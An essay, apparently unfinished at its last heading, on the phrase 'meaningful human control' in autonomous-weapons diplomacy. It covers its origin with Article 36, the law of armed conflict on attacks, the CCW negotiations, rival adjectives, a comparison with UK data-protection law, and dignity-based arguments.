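# Meaningful human control as a placeholder, and the alternatives "sufficient", "adequate", "necessary" and "appropriate"

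## Autonomous weapons and the rules on attack

"Meaningful human control" is a phrase from arms-control diplomacy for the role humans should keep when weapons can find and attack targets on their own. The British organisation Article 36, which works for public scrutiny of weapons, coined it as a starting point for discussion. Diplomats and lawyers have since proposed replacing "meaningful" with other adjectives, including "sufficient", "adequate", "necessary", "appropriate" and "effective". The choice between them depends on how autonomous weapons work, what the law of armed conflict requires of the people who use them, and how states make decisions in the UN forum that deals with the subject.

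### Autonomous weapon systems and their critical functions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation behind the Geneva Conventions, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets (apply force to them) without further human intervention. Many states use a similar definition. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how such a system works. After a person switches it on, its sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight or electromagnetic signals, and it strikes when the readings match a target profile. A target profile is the sensor data that the system treats as indicating a target, such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The user does not choose the particular object and will probably not know beforehand exactly when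 or where the system will strike.

An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. The ICRC regards the landmine, which a footstep or passing vehicle sets off, as a rudimentary autonomous weapon. The definition excludes a drone that steers itself to a target a person has already chosen, and software that only advises a human decision-maker.

The autonomy that matters is autonomy in particular tasks, which the literature calls the critical functions. Article 36, in a background paper of April 2016, lists them as identifying, selecting and applying force to targets. An earlier ICRC list, cited by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), has acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking. The difference can have legal consequences. The December 2025 draft of the *Rolling Text* (2025), by the UN expert group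 on "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (the CCW GGE on LAWS), covers systems that "identify, select, and engage" a target. If a weapon must perform all three functions to count, one that performs only two of them falls outside the rules. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported worry on this point after "identify" returned to the draft. Delegates had also quarrelled over the word "lethal", as Varella (2025) described in *Make It or Break It*.

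Another possible loophole is that a commander could choose a class of targets, such as tanks, and leave the weapon to find the individual tanks, which raises the question of whether a human has selected the target. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the expert group said in September 2026 that a system still counts as autonomous if it itself determines which objects within the class to engage.

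Two weapons show how broad the definition is. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends a warship against incoming missiles. In its automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires without waiting for an order, because the crew may have only seconds to respond. Its target profile is narrow (small, fast objects heading for the ship), and few civilian objects fit it. The gun stays on the ship and has a short range. A crew member can watch it work and stop it.

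A loitering munition is an explosive drone that circles over an area until its sensors find a match for its target profile, then dives. The Harpy, which homes in on radars, is already in service, and UNIDIR notes that no human approves its specific targets. A munition of this kind could also be given a profile for army trucks and launched over a district with working roads. The ICRC warns about nearly the same case, in which soldiers have taken over ordinary utility trucks and civilians fleeing in trucks of a similar shape could easily trigger the weapon.

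Both weapons select and engage targets without further human intervention, so both are autonomous weapon systems. They differ in what they can hit, their range, how long they stay active and whether anybody can call them off. These are some of the parameters of control, the features of a weapon, its use and its user that determine how much control a person has. Current military practice mostly resembles the ship's gun. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and almost always with an operator supervising in real time. The ICRC worries that this practice is becoming less restrictive as armed forces take an interest in swarms, mobile "offensive" systems and a wider range of targets.

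### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law (IHL) is the law of armed conflict. Its main rules on attack are in *Additional Protocol I* (1977) to the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC holds that the core of these rules is also customary law and so binds states that are not party to the Protocol.

Distinction is the duty to direct operations only against combatants and military objectives. Article 52 sets a two-part test for objects. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank or warship meets the test by its nature, almost anywhere. A hotel meets it only while troops are living there, and a civilian truck only while it is carrying soldiers to the front.

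People's legal status can change even faster. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers gain protection once they surrender or wounds leave them defenceless. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to fire it. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law, and it wants a treaty to ban them.

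Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". There is no formula for what is excessive, so the attacker has to estimate, before acting, who will be near the target and what military advantage destroying it will bring at that moment. Someone who releases a munition to hunt for trucks for several hours knows neither with any precision.

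Article 57 sets out the precautions attackers must take in the face of such uncertainty. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, give effective warning where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive. The duty to cancel is hard to meet with a weapon that is too fast or too remote for anyone to stop. In the ICRC's view, the weapon's design does not excuse the attacker. If the attacker could feasibly have spared civilians by using another weapon that left time for a person to intervene, the law may require that weapon.

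Taking these duties together, the ICRC concludes that before activating the system, the user must be satisfied that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for the whole time that the system is active. The ship's gun has few possible strikes, and they are much alike, but the truck-hunter over a populated district has too many to foresee unless somebody first limits the area, the time or the list of targets.

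### What counts as one attack

Most of these duties apply to each "attack", so much depends on how attacks are counted. Article 49 of *Additional Protocol I* defines them as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", which gives no way to count them. War-crimes case law collected by the Case Matrix Network draws on a commentary that describes an attack as a specific military operation limited in time and place. This helps, but it sets no specific limits on duration or area. It leaves unclear whether the user of a munition that can strike ten times has launched one attack or ten, and whether the attack begins when the user activates the system or when a truck drives into view.

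The ICRC counts each occasion on which the system selects and engages a person or object as an attack. It holds that the attack begins when the system is activated, because that is the last point at which a human can make the legal assessment. It acknowledges that views differ. Article 36 defines an attack more loosely, so that one attack may include several applications of force against several objects, provided it has some boundary in space, time or concept.

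In a hypothetical case, a commander releases a group of munitions over a district for six hours, and they make twenty strikes. If each strike is an attack, the strike on a lone army truck beside a crowded market may well be disproportionate, whatever the other nineteen achieve. If the six hours are a single attack, the deaths at the market are weighed against everything the group destroyed, and may no longer look excessive. Article 36 fears that autonomy will broaden the meaning of "an attack" in this way, from a local, tactical event towards the whole campaign, until human legal judgement is too general to protect anyone.

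The law already leaves some room for such counting. France, Germany and the United Kingdom are among the states that measure military advantage against the attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, such as those on several radars in one air-defence network, but insists that the whole must be a finite event. Unconnected strikes must be weighed separately.

### Why the law addresses people

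Article 57 places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These are human beings, and governments have shown little interest in disputing this. In a summary of possible points of consensus, one chair of the UN expert group wrote that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not machines" (reported by Digital Watch in *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*).

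Article 36 argues that a weapon programmed to fire at heat patterns common to armoured vehicles is running a process, while the commander applies the law by predicting what that process will do and judging whether the result would be lawful. Because the rules require a judgement about a specific objective in the circumstances of the time, a person has to make that judgement and have some means of acting on it. Better sensors would not change the argument, because it depends on whom the law binds rather than on how well machines perform.

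Article 36 concedes that existing law does not straightforwardly impose a narrow constraint on what an autonomous weapon may do. For example, a commander who activates a system over a whole province for a month is still a human being deciding upon an attack. IHL requires human judgement but does not state how specific, recent or well informed it must be, and the various adjectives for human control are attempts to fill this gap.

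### Weapon reviews

States have one procedure for catching unlawful weapons early, the weapon review. Article 36 of the Protocol, from which the organisation took its name, requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use. If they find that no one can direct it at a specific military objective, or limit its effects as the law requires, it is indiscriminate by nature and the state may not use it at all.

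Reviewers of an autonomous weapon need to be able to predict what it will do. The ICRC doubts that they can where machine learning allows the system's behaviour to change after activation, and it holds that a change affecting how the system selects or engages targets calls for a new review. Even a weapon that passes review may be unlawful in a particular attack. The truck-hunter might be lawful against an armoured column in empty desert but unlawful over a market town, and only the commander at the time can tell whether the attack would be lawful.

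Some governments think weapons reviews and existing law are enough. Article 36 objects that if autonomous weapons widen what counts as an attack, a review that relies on the widened concept will approve more than it should. The ICRC objects that reviews alone will not produce a common limit, because each state reviews its own weapons and states disagree about what IHL already requires of them.

### The Geneva talks and the weight of an adjective

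States have sought a common limit mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN framework treaty with five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. One protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had fielded them, and supporters of new rules cite it as a precedent. The parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and in 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over. Since 2024 the GGE has worked from a "rolling text", its chair's successive drafts of elements for a possible instrument.

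The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus (Le Poidevin, 2026, for Reuters), so in practice a single state can block a text by objecting to one word. In November 2026 Russia refused the verb "negotiate" and the conference settled for "elaborate" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). A qualifier for "human control" therefore has to be acceptable to governments that want very different things. At a preparatory meeting two months before the conference, Russia's delegate said that states should decide the forms of control for themselves, while Austria's delegate wanted a protocol that would "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable", according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

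Where that line falls may depend on the qualifier. Many states favour a "two-tier" approach, which a group of them set out in a working paper for the CCW (2025). It would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the design and use of others. If a treaty bans every system that cannot operate under human control of the required kind, the adjective determines which systems are banned. If it only obliges states to ensure such control, the adjective determines how tightly they must restrict weapons that remain legal, and systems that already meet the standard are unaffected. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) pressed for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, because the draft then under discussion contained only the duty to ensure it.

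Whether the ship's gun and the truck-hunter would pass a test of human control depends on how control is defined. UNIDIR found that some people take control to mean that an operator makes every decision to attack a given target, while others think sound design and reliable performance are enough. Both weapons fail the stricter test when they run automatically, but both could pass the looser one, so a state that wants to ban the truck-hunter and keep its naval guns needs a standard somewhere in between. There is a real risk of making the standard too strict. UNIDIR cites the analyst Paul Scharre's observation that large numbers of existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards for meaningful control proposed in 2014.

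An adjective alone cannot supply such a standard, and Human Rights Watch itself told the GGE that the term matters less than how the text characterises control. That leaves three questions. Why did Article 36 choose a word as open as "meaningful"? What would change if a treaty said "sufficient", "necessary" or "appropriate" instead? And whichever word they chose, what would states still have to define about the weapon, its use and its user?

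## Why "meaningful human control" was chosen as a placeholder

### The 2013 paper on British policy

Article 36 coined the phrase in April 2013, in a commentary on British policy. A month earlier, a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, had told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The ministry imagined an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" for the aircraft to fire based on its own sensors without consulting anyone, and that this would be "entirely legal" so long as the controlling system properly assessed the principles of IHL.

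The government could hold both positions because "human control" on its own excludes so little. Article 36 observed that nobody envisages a weapon operating without some mission parameters set by a human, and that this alone is clearly not enough. It asked the government to "commit to, and elaborate, meaningful human control over individual attacks", and made its own first attempt to elaborate the term. People planning an attack would need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was proposed as a target, and the weapon's likely effects there. A human operator would have to start the attack by a positive action, and those responsible would have to answer for the outcome. Article 36 later reworked these requirements into four "key elements".

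The paper came out on 23 April, the day Article 36 hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to the organisation's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). Some later accounts date the phrase to 2014 instead. Crootof's *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) traces its first influential use to a briefing that Article 36 wrote for the CCW's expert meeting in May 2014, where many diplomats would have encountered it. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* (2024) credits Richard Moyes, Article 36's director, with coining the phrase.

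The term "human control" was already in use. A group of experts had warned of the loss of human control in a statement issued in Berlin in 2010, and UNIDIR found the term in a 2012 US Department of Defense directive. Article 36 added "meaningful" and the phrase "over individual attacks". Others adopted "meaningful" but often left out the rest, and by 2014 UNIDIR was asking whether people meant control over weapon systems, their critical functions or attacks.

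### Two premises and a threshold

Article 36 published the reasoning behind the phrase in April 2016, in its own background paper and in a companion paper by Roff and Moyes (2016), *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Both papers start from the same two premises:

1. People broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control whatsoever.
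2. A person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not exercising human control in a substantive sense.

Article 36 concludes that some human control is required and that it must be in some way substantial. The organisation uses "meaningful" to name that threshold.

The premise about machines without any human control is a claim about opinion, and it has good support as one. Kakko (2022), in *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept*, reported that no party to the CCW had publicly endorsed weapons entirely out of human control. But this is easy to agree on because the condition is so easy to meet. Crootof describes a hypothetical state that regards the original programming as enough control, and cites an account of the 2014 meeting in which an American delegate implied that humans would of course control autonomous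 weapons because they had programmed them. On that reading, a loitering munition that hunts for trucks over a populated district is under human control, and the premise applies to hardly any weapon that an army is likely to build.

The premise about the button contributes more to the argument. Article 36 (2015) gave an early version in a briefing for members of parliament, writing that control must be more than a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer. Kakko illustrates the premise with a person in a box who only answers yes or no to suggestions on a screen. With no reason to doubt the machine, the person will keep agreeing with it, a tendency known as automation bias. Crootof describes a poorly trained operator who pushes a button whenever a red light goes on, and calls this operator a "human rubber stamp" and probably a scapegoat.

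Understanding matters even when the results are good, because the law on attack calls for a human judgement about the particular target, and an operator who does not know what the prompt means has not made one. Kakko gives a weaker reason. He or she compares a person who makes the right choice 99 times out of 100 with a machine that does equally well, and argues that the person is still needed because someone has to bear legal and moral responsibility for the hundredth case. This can't be the whole answer, since the operator who obeys the red light can also take the blame.

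Understanding also does not guarantee that anybody will be held responsible. Crootof points out that a well-informed operator might deploy a well-tested system that then commits a serious violation nobody intended. On Crootof's account, international criminal law requires wilful action, so nobody could be convicted under it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it only places the threshold somewhere above pressing a button on cue, without indicating how far above. At the other extreme, Crootof thinks there is little doubt that a well-trained, informed person who monitors and approves every action of a weapon is in meaningful control. The ship's gun in automatic mode and the truck-hunting munition both fall between these extremes. The premises also do not show that control has to apply to each individual attack. That requirement rests on Article 36's separate argument about the law.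 Roff and Moyes call the concept "a space for discussion and negotiation", and expect the decision about where to draw the line to be political rather than purely technical.

### Why "meaningful" and not another word

In 2016 Article 36 gave several reasons for preferring "meaningful". The word is broad and general, whereas "appropriate" depends on context. It derives from an overarching principle, whereas "effective" and "sufficient" are based on outcomes. It also suggests human meaning rather than something "administrative, technical or bureaucratic".

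These brief reasons support "meaningful" more as a term for starting a negotiation than as one for the final agreement. Breadth helps bring philosophers, engineers and generals into the same discussion, but it is a drawback in a rule that a commander has to apply. The contrast with outcomes is a stronger reason. Control has to be "effective" or "sufficient" for some purpose, and if that purpose is accurate strikes, a reliable enough machine might seem to need very little human control. The principle that people should decide on the use of force would still apply as machines improved.

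Article 36 did not consider the choice of adjective very important. It conceded that any of the adjectives would be vague until states decided which elements of control to require. It suspected that some of the resistance to "meaningful" came from officials who were uneasy about a formula that states had not initiated. The researcher Merel Ekelhof later compared the rival concepts in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018) and found many parallels once the labels were set aside, with most disputes "confined to the margins".

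Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a discussion paper for the first meeting of the GGE that November, calls "meaningful human control" a placeholder for the recognition that "some capacity for human control is necessary" and that its parameters need further elaboration. It adds that states could equally choose "sufficient", "adequate" or "necessary", though the words differ subtly. "Meaningful" arguably brings in concerns about dignity, while "sufficient" implies a minimum. The paper switches freely between "adequate", "sufficient" and "necessary" control.

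In 2013, Article 36 wanted efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons to focus mainly on a "robust definition" of meaningful human control. By 2017, it advised against a detailed definition and recommended a broad principle, with guidance for the officials who review weapons. These officials would apply a set of smaller tests, such as whether a commander can understand the place where the system will apply force. Because the tests interact, a system with broad target profiles might have to be limited to a smaller area and a shorter time than one with narrow profiles. Under this later approach, the phrase could remain in a treaty permanently if the guidance accompanied it.

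### Discussing control before defining autonomy

The placeholder had a tactical advantage because it let negotiators discuss the human role first and postpone defining autonomous weapons. To write that definition, they would have to agree on what autonomy is and predict technologies that may not exist yet, and they would worry that it might cover weapons they already own. UNIDIR thought that the phrase also gave governments and publics a common language whatever their technical knowledge, and drew attention away from speculation about future capabilities.

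States could then define the weapons by the human control they lacked. In 2016 Article 36 proposed a working definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems as weapons "operating with elements of autonomy and without the necessary forms of human control". *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), published the same month by Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School, similarly describes fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control.

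By 2017 the need for a placeholder was clear. Some states used "lethal autonomous weapon systems" for a broad category that included acceptable weapons, while others used it only for unacceptable ones. Some tried to protect their existing weapons by defining the term so that no such systems yet existed. Article 36 replied that diplomats had invented the term, so it had no correct definition. A naval gun might count as a "lethal autonomous weapon system" under the broad usage but not the narrow one. Under either usage, whether the gun was acceptable would depend on whether it allowed enough human control, so states could draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons in the same place.

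The disadvantage of defining weapons by what they lack is that nobody can tell which weapons are banned without first knowing what meaningful human control is. Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, complained in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) that the 2013 paper already used the phrase in two senses, as something for the government to commit to and as a test for prohibiting weapons. The two uses are more compatible than Zamani allows, because a duty to keep attacks under a certain kind of control implies a ban on weapons that make such control impossible. Zamani also ties the phrase to Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which covers weapon reviews, apparently confusing the article with the organisation of the same name.

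Diplomats use the term constructive ambiguity for adopting wording loose enough for all parties to accept, in the hope of settling its meaning later. Crootof defends it as a normal way to make international law, which depends on the consent of states. For example, states agreed that everyone has a right to life while disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment. A flexible standard can also rule out extreme developments in a new technology without tying the law to the machines that exist when it is written.

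But states can agree to require meaningful human control while disagreeing about what it means. Crootof imagines one state that takes it to mean informed human approval of every action, a second that is satisfied if an operator can watch and veto, and a third that considers the programming enough. Other people may also define the term before the negotiators do. Project Ploughshares reports that Roff, who helped to develop the concept, later objected that it had come to mean a level of physical control that nobody expects over weapons in general. Roff regards control over the use of force as a matter of processes, rules and institutions.

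### The charge of vagueness

Several states at the CCW's 2015 expert meeting found the concept "too vague, subjective and unclear", according to the chair's report, which Crootof quotes. Ten years later, Zamani argued that the phrase had still not provided a clear and enforceable standard. It is not a recognised military term, and some supporters treat it as a moral imperative, others as an operational test or a means of complying with existing law. The elements that states listed for a UN report in 2024 included the ability to interrupt or deactivate the system, but some munitions cannot be recalled once launched, so Zamani doubts that one list can suit every kind of system. Zamani concludes that the phrase works better as a framework for design, weapon reviews and accountability than as a test for use on the battlefield.

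Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, largely blames the adjective "meaningful" for the failure of the talks. For some people, "meaningful" control implies a hand on the trigger, while others extend it to an engineer who codes part of the targeting software during development. Holland Michel argues that the word has lost whatever meaning it had through years of quarrelling, and proposes "mindful" instead.

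Kakko also describes a deadlock over terminology, but defends "meaningful human control". Plain "human control" is already common ground, but the person in the box would satisfy it, so Kakko argues that "meaningful" adds something states need. Kakko suggests that states accept the concept in at least a rudimentary form and get on with regulation.

Holland Michel probably attributes too much to one word, since a government that does not want binding rules can object to any adjective. The article itself mentions multilateral dysfunction as another cause. The Dutch foreign and defence ministers, Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), told their parliament that the consensus rule complicated the talks and that major military powers had little interest in moving to another forum.

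Zamani's version is harder to answer, at least for a treaty. An undefined phrase is acceptable in a debate meant to define it, but if states put it into a binding text without defining it, each could certify its own weapons under its own interpretation.

One common reply is that law is full of open standards. Courts apply "reasonable" and "proportionate" every day without a formula. UNIDIR pointed out that the law of war leaves "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects" undefined, and Crootof makes the same comparison. The meaning of these terms is clear in extreme cases, though people can disagree in good faith about the cases in between.

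The history of landmines shows how much a general standard can leave unsettled. As Crootof recounts, campaigners argued that anti-personnel mines were already unlawful because they were inherently indiscriminate. The United States answered that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not. The general standard could not resolve the dispute, and supporters of a ban eventually went outside the CCW to obtain specific rules. An open standard needs somebody with the authority to say what it requires. British data-protection law, which uses almost the same phrase, shows how that works.

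### "Meaningful human involvement" in British data law

The UK's data-protection rules give people special protection when an organisation makes an important decision about them solely by automated means, for example when software refuses somebody a loan. This gives organisations an incentive to have an employee click "approve" at the end of the process. Article 36's premise about the button describes the same problem. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review in automated decisions, warns that a token check is not enough and asks for review that is "timely, meaningful, and competent".

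Parliament used the word "meaningful" in section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under that section, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, the organisation must tell them about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions apply to sensitive data.

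Parliament enacted "meaningful" as a placeholder. The Act does not define the word, but it names one factor that anyone applying the test must consider, which is how far the decision was reached by profiling (automated assessment of a person's characteristics or behaviour). A minister can fill in the meaning by making regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that declare whether there is meaningful human involvement in certain kinds of case.

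The same section sets a different test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is "entirely automated" only if no human being has an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" it. The employee who clicks "approve" without reading has had that opportunity, so the decision does not count as entirely automated. Since Parliament wrote this weaker test for the intelligence services and required "meaningful" involvement elsewhere, a court would have reason to read "meaningful" as requiring more than a chance to intervene.

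Regulators and individual cases can both add detail. The law firm Kennedys, in *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* (2025), reported that the Information Commissioner's Office planned updated guidance for spring 2026, and advised clients to watch for regulations defining "meaningful". Kakko describes a case in Finland, where the tax administration was making about 120,000 decisions a year with no official involved. A deputy ombudsman examined complaints and ruled the procedure unconstitutional, partly because Finnish law required a named human contact for each decision.

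The reply about open standards is right that a legislature can put an undefined "meaningful" into binding law and that lawyers can work with it. But the British version relies on a minister who can specify cases, a regulator that issues guidance, and people who can contest a decision and have a human review it. A person killed in a strike cannot contest the decision, and the CCW has no equivalent of the minister because its parties would need consensus to specify anything.

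Crootof hopes that states will work out what the standard means by applying it in their weapon reviews. They would need to see one another's reasoning, but Article 36 noted in 2013 that Britain did not publish its reviews. Common guidance of the kind Article 36 proposed in 2017 would narrow the differences in how states interpret the standard, though each state would still judge its own weapons.

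### The Dutch argument that the law already contains the standard

Other critics agreed with the standard but saw no need to write it into a new rule. The Netherlands took this position in an October 2017 working paper for the GGE. According to Article 36, which quotes the paper, the Dutch government regarded meaningful human control as "a standard deriving from existing legislation and practices", and gave this as one reason for leaving it out of any specific legal text.

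The Dutch were not hostile to the phrase. Two of the government's advisory bodies had written a report on the need for meaningful human control in 2015, and the government officially responded the following March (Asser Institute, 2016). The 2017 paper rejected "outright" fully autonomous weapons that lacked such control. The concept also links naturally to existing law. As Hoekstra and Ollongren later explained, the duties of IHL fall on individuals, and human control preserves their judgement. If so, using a weapon that makes such judgement impossible is already unlawful. The Government of the Netherlands told the GGE in 2019 that the existing legal framework was enough, and that meaningful human control should play an important part in weapon reviews.

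Article 36 agrees that the law assumes human judgement over attacks, but argues that the principle, "even if implicit in the current law, should be made explicit", because autonomy threatens to erode the legal terms the principle depends on. For example, if "an attack" comes to cover a week of strikes across a province, a single human decision at the start will satisfy the letter of the law.

The British doctrine note is good evidence for this reply. It considered the same treaties as the Dutch and concluded that an aircraft could lawfully fire without human authorisation. In 2013, Article 36 had argued that if the British government believed existing law ruled out such weapons, it should say so and support a text that made this explicit. If the government did not believe this, Article 36 argued, there was all the more reason for a new rule.

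Writing the principle down has its own risks. The word "meaningful" can be stretched just as "attack" can, so it protects civilians only as far as states specify what it requires. The chair's 2015 report also records a warning that using the phrase as a legal criterion could undermine existing targeting law by introducing ambiguity.

In Crootof's example, a commander who must choose between a precision-guided missile and a piloted bomber might feel obliged to send the bomber because a pilot has more control up to the last moment, even though the missile would endanger fewer civilians and fewer of the commander's own troops. Crootof proposes treating distinction, proportionality and precautions as minimum requirements, and rejecting any reading of "meaningful human control" that increases the risk to soldiers and civilians for the sake of control. This would limit how far an interpretation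 could go wrong, but it would leave the amount of control undecided wherever the existing rules don't address it.

The Dutch government has since changed its mind about the need for a rule. In June 2022 Hoekstra and Ollongren backed a ban on fully autonomous weapons and further specification of the existing rules, for example in a CCW protocol. By 2024 the government wanted a legally binding instrument to prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in accordance with international law. It still presented this as specifying existing law, so it kept the premise of its 2017 argument but no longer concluded that a new rule was unnecessary.

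Even then the ministers declined to endorse a definition of meaningful human control. They wrote that the degree of control required differs between a missile approaching over the open sea and chaotic fighting in a densely populated area. But they accepted their advisers' criteria for exercising control as a good basis for regulation: the nature of the target, the duration of use, the geographical scope, the circumstances, and the interaction between human and machine.

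## "Meaningful" control and human dignity

Article 36 remarked in 2017 that "meaningful" arguably brings in the right to dignity, but did not explain how. It probably does so because the word has two senses. Meaningful control can be a substantial amount of control, more than an operator has when pressing a button on cue, or it can be control that means something to the person exercising it. Suppose two officers each approve a lawful strike on four soldiers. The first understands that the shapes on the screen are people and accepts responsibility for killing them, while the second sees only the eleventh correct match of the day. If control exists only to produce lawful results, both officers had enough of it, but only the first made a decision to kill that was meaningful in the second sense.

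Article 36's paper gives some support to this reading, because it lists a possible "moral deficit in the use of force" separately from the danger that autonomous weapons will prevent people from applying the law properly. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights connects control to dignity more firmly. Its 2015 general comment on the right to life treats it as protecting a "dignified life", and also requires meaningful human control over machines that select human targets. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions from 2010 to 2016, relies on both statements in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017).

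But the word "meaningful" cannot by itself add a right to a treaty. A state could promise meaningful control, interpret this as substantial control, and never consider dignity. Whether it should consider dignity depends on an argument by Heyns and others about who may decide to kill.

### The argument from recognition

Heyns set out the argument in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. He asked whether letting machines decide whom to kill would be inherently wrong even if autonomous weapons could comply with IHL and would save lives on average. The question covered enemy fighters as well as civilians. If it was wrong, he wrote, no level of technical competence could justify using the weapons.

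The argument's first premise is that killing a person is permissible only if whoever decides to do it recognises the victim as a person. The second is that a machine cannot recognise anyone in this way. It follows that a human must make the decision.

Heyns bases the premise about machines on the observation that they "lack morality and mortality". They do not understand what a life is worth, and they have no life to lose. He concedes that some humans also lack this understanding, but holds that machines by their nature can never have it. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2018) reviews critics who mostly object to the claim about dignity rather than to this premise.

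Heyns supports the premise about recognition with comparisons from peacetime law. Many lawyers regard a mandatory death penalty as a violation of the right to life, because the legislature condemns everyone who meets certain criteria and no judge considers whether a particular person should die. In 2006 the German Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because shooting it down would violate the dignity of those on board. Heyns finds the same fault in programming a fully autonomous weapon, because somebody decides in advance, about a hypothetical case, that a category of people may die.

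The comparisons don't fit war very well. IHL normally lets soldiers attack enemy soldiers because of their status alone. Heyns acknowledges that IHL, unlike human rights law, does not limit killing to a last resort against an imminent threat. He still thinks a person must consider, as far as possible, whether force is necessary in the particular case.

The philosopher Peter Asaro reaches a similar conclusion from IHL. By Sharkey's account, he argues that IHL presupposes human combatants because its rules need interpretation and cannot work like the rules of chess. Heyns draws on Asaro to argue that people cannot delegate a power they do not have, and that they have no authority to kill without deliberating. On this argument, a killing that no human has deliberated on is "arbitrary", and human rights law forbids arbitrary killing.

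Heyns concludes that human deliberation is needed "somewhere in the decision-making loop", but not necessarily for each release of force. He allows that control might be meaningful even if people only programmed the weapon and could override it, provided they had time to do so. This is hard to reconcile with his objection to deciding in advance. An officer who sends a weapon to kill every armed man in a valley has deliberated, but only about a category of people. The override addresses the objection only if somebody considers each man before the weapon fires.

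### The victim, the killer and the data

Writers who appeal to dignity do not always mean the same person's dignity. Sharkey discusses a 2018 report for Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation that separates the rights of the person under attack from the duties of the attacker. Heyns appeals to the dignity of both and also objects that autonomous weapons reduce people to data.

One argument from human dignity is that a victim should have a chance of mercy. Heyns writes that when humans fight wars, an attack must pass two thresholds. It must be lawful, and a human being must also judge it warranted in the particular case. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler could have shot down a damaged Allied bomber and qualified for a medal, but he escorted it to safety instead. An autonomous weapon removes the second threshold. Heyns concedes that most people under fire have no real chance of appealing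 to the enemy's humanity, but thinks it matters that the hope is not completely excluded. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *Filling the Empty Box*, similarly object that such weapons would rule out any appeal to shared humanity in advance and in every case.

Heyns thinks the side that uses the weapon also loses dignity. Moral agents make choices and take responsibility for the outcomes, and people who leave killing to machines give up part of that role. In his 2013 report, he recalled that leaders who had personally made the central military decisions of the world wars went on to found the United Nations. He later warned that people would have less incentive to prevent wars if machines did the killing. His claim about moral agency does not depend on this prediction, which may prove wrong.

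One objection is that autonomous weapons treat their victims as data. Heyns writes that the weapon reduces them to "the 0's and 1's of the digital code", so that one person's death is indistinguishable from the next. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) described human life reduced to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". Heyns's 2013 report cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow for the claim that the weapons treat people like "vermin" to be exterminated.

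These versions call for different kinds of control. Somebody must be able to hold fire shortly before the strike to preserve a chance of mercy. The killer might still exercise moral agency by deciding earlier, as long as they understood what the weapon would do and accepted responsibility for it. The complaint about data also applies beyond autonomous weapons, because an officer who approves names from a list compiled by software may know the victims only as data. Heyns thinks meaningful human control solves this problem, but it can do so only if the officer considers the people the data describe.

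### Objections and replies

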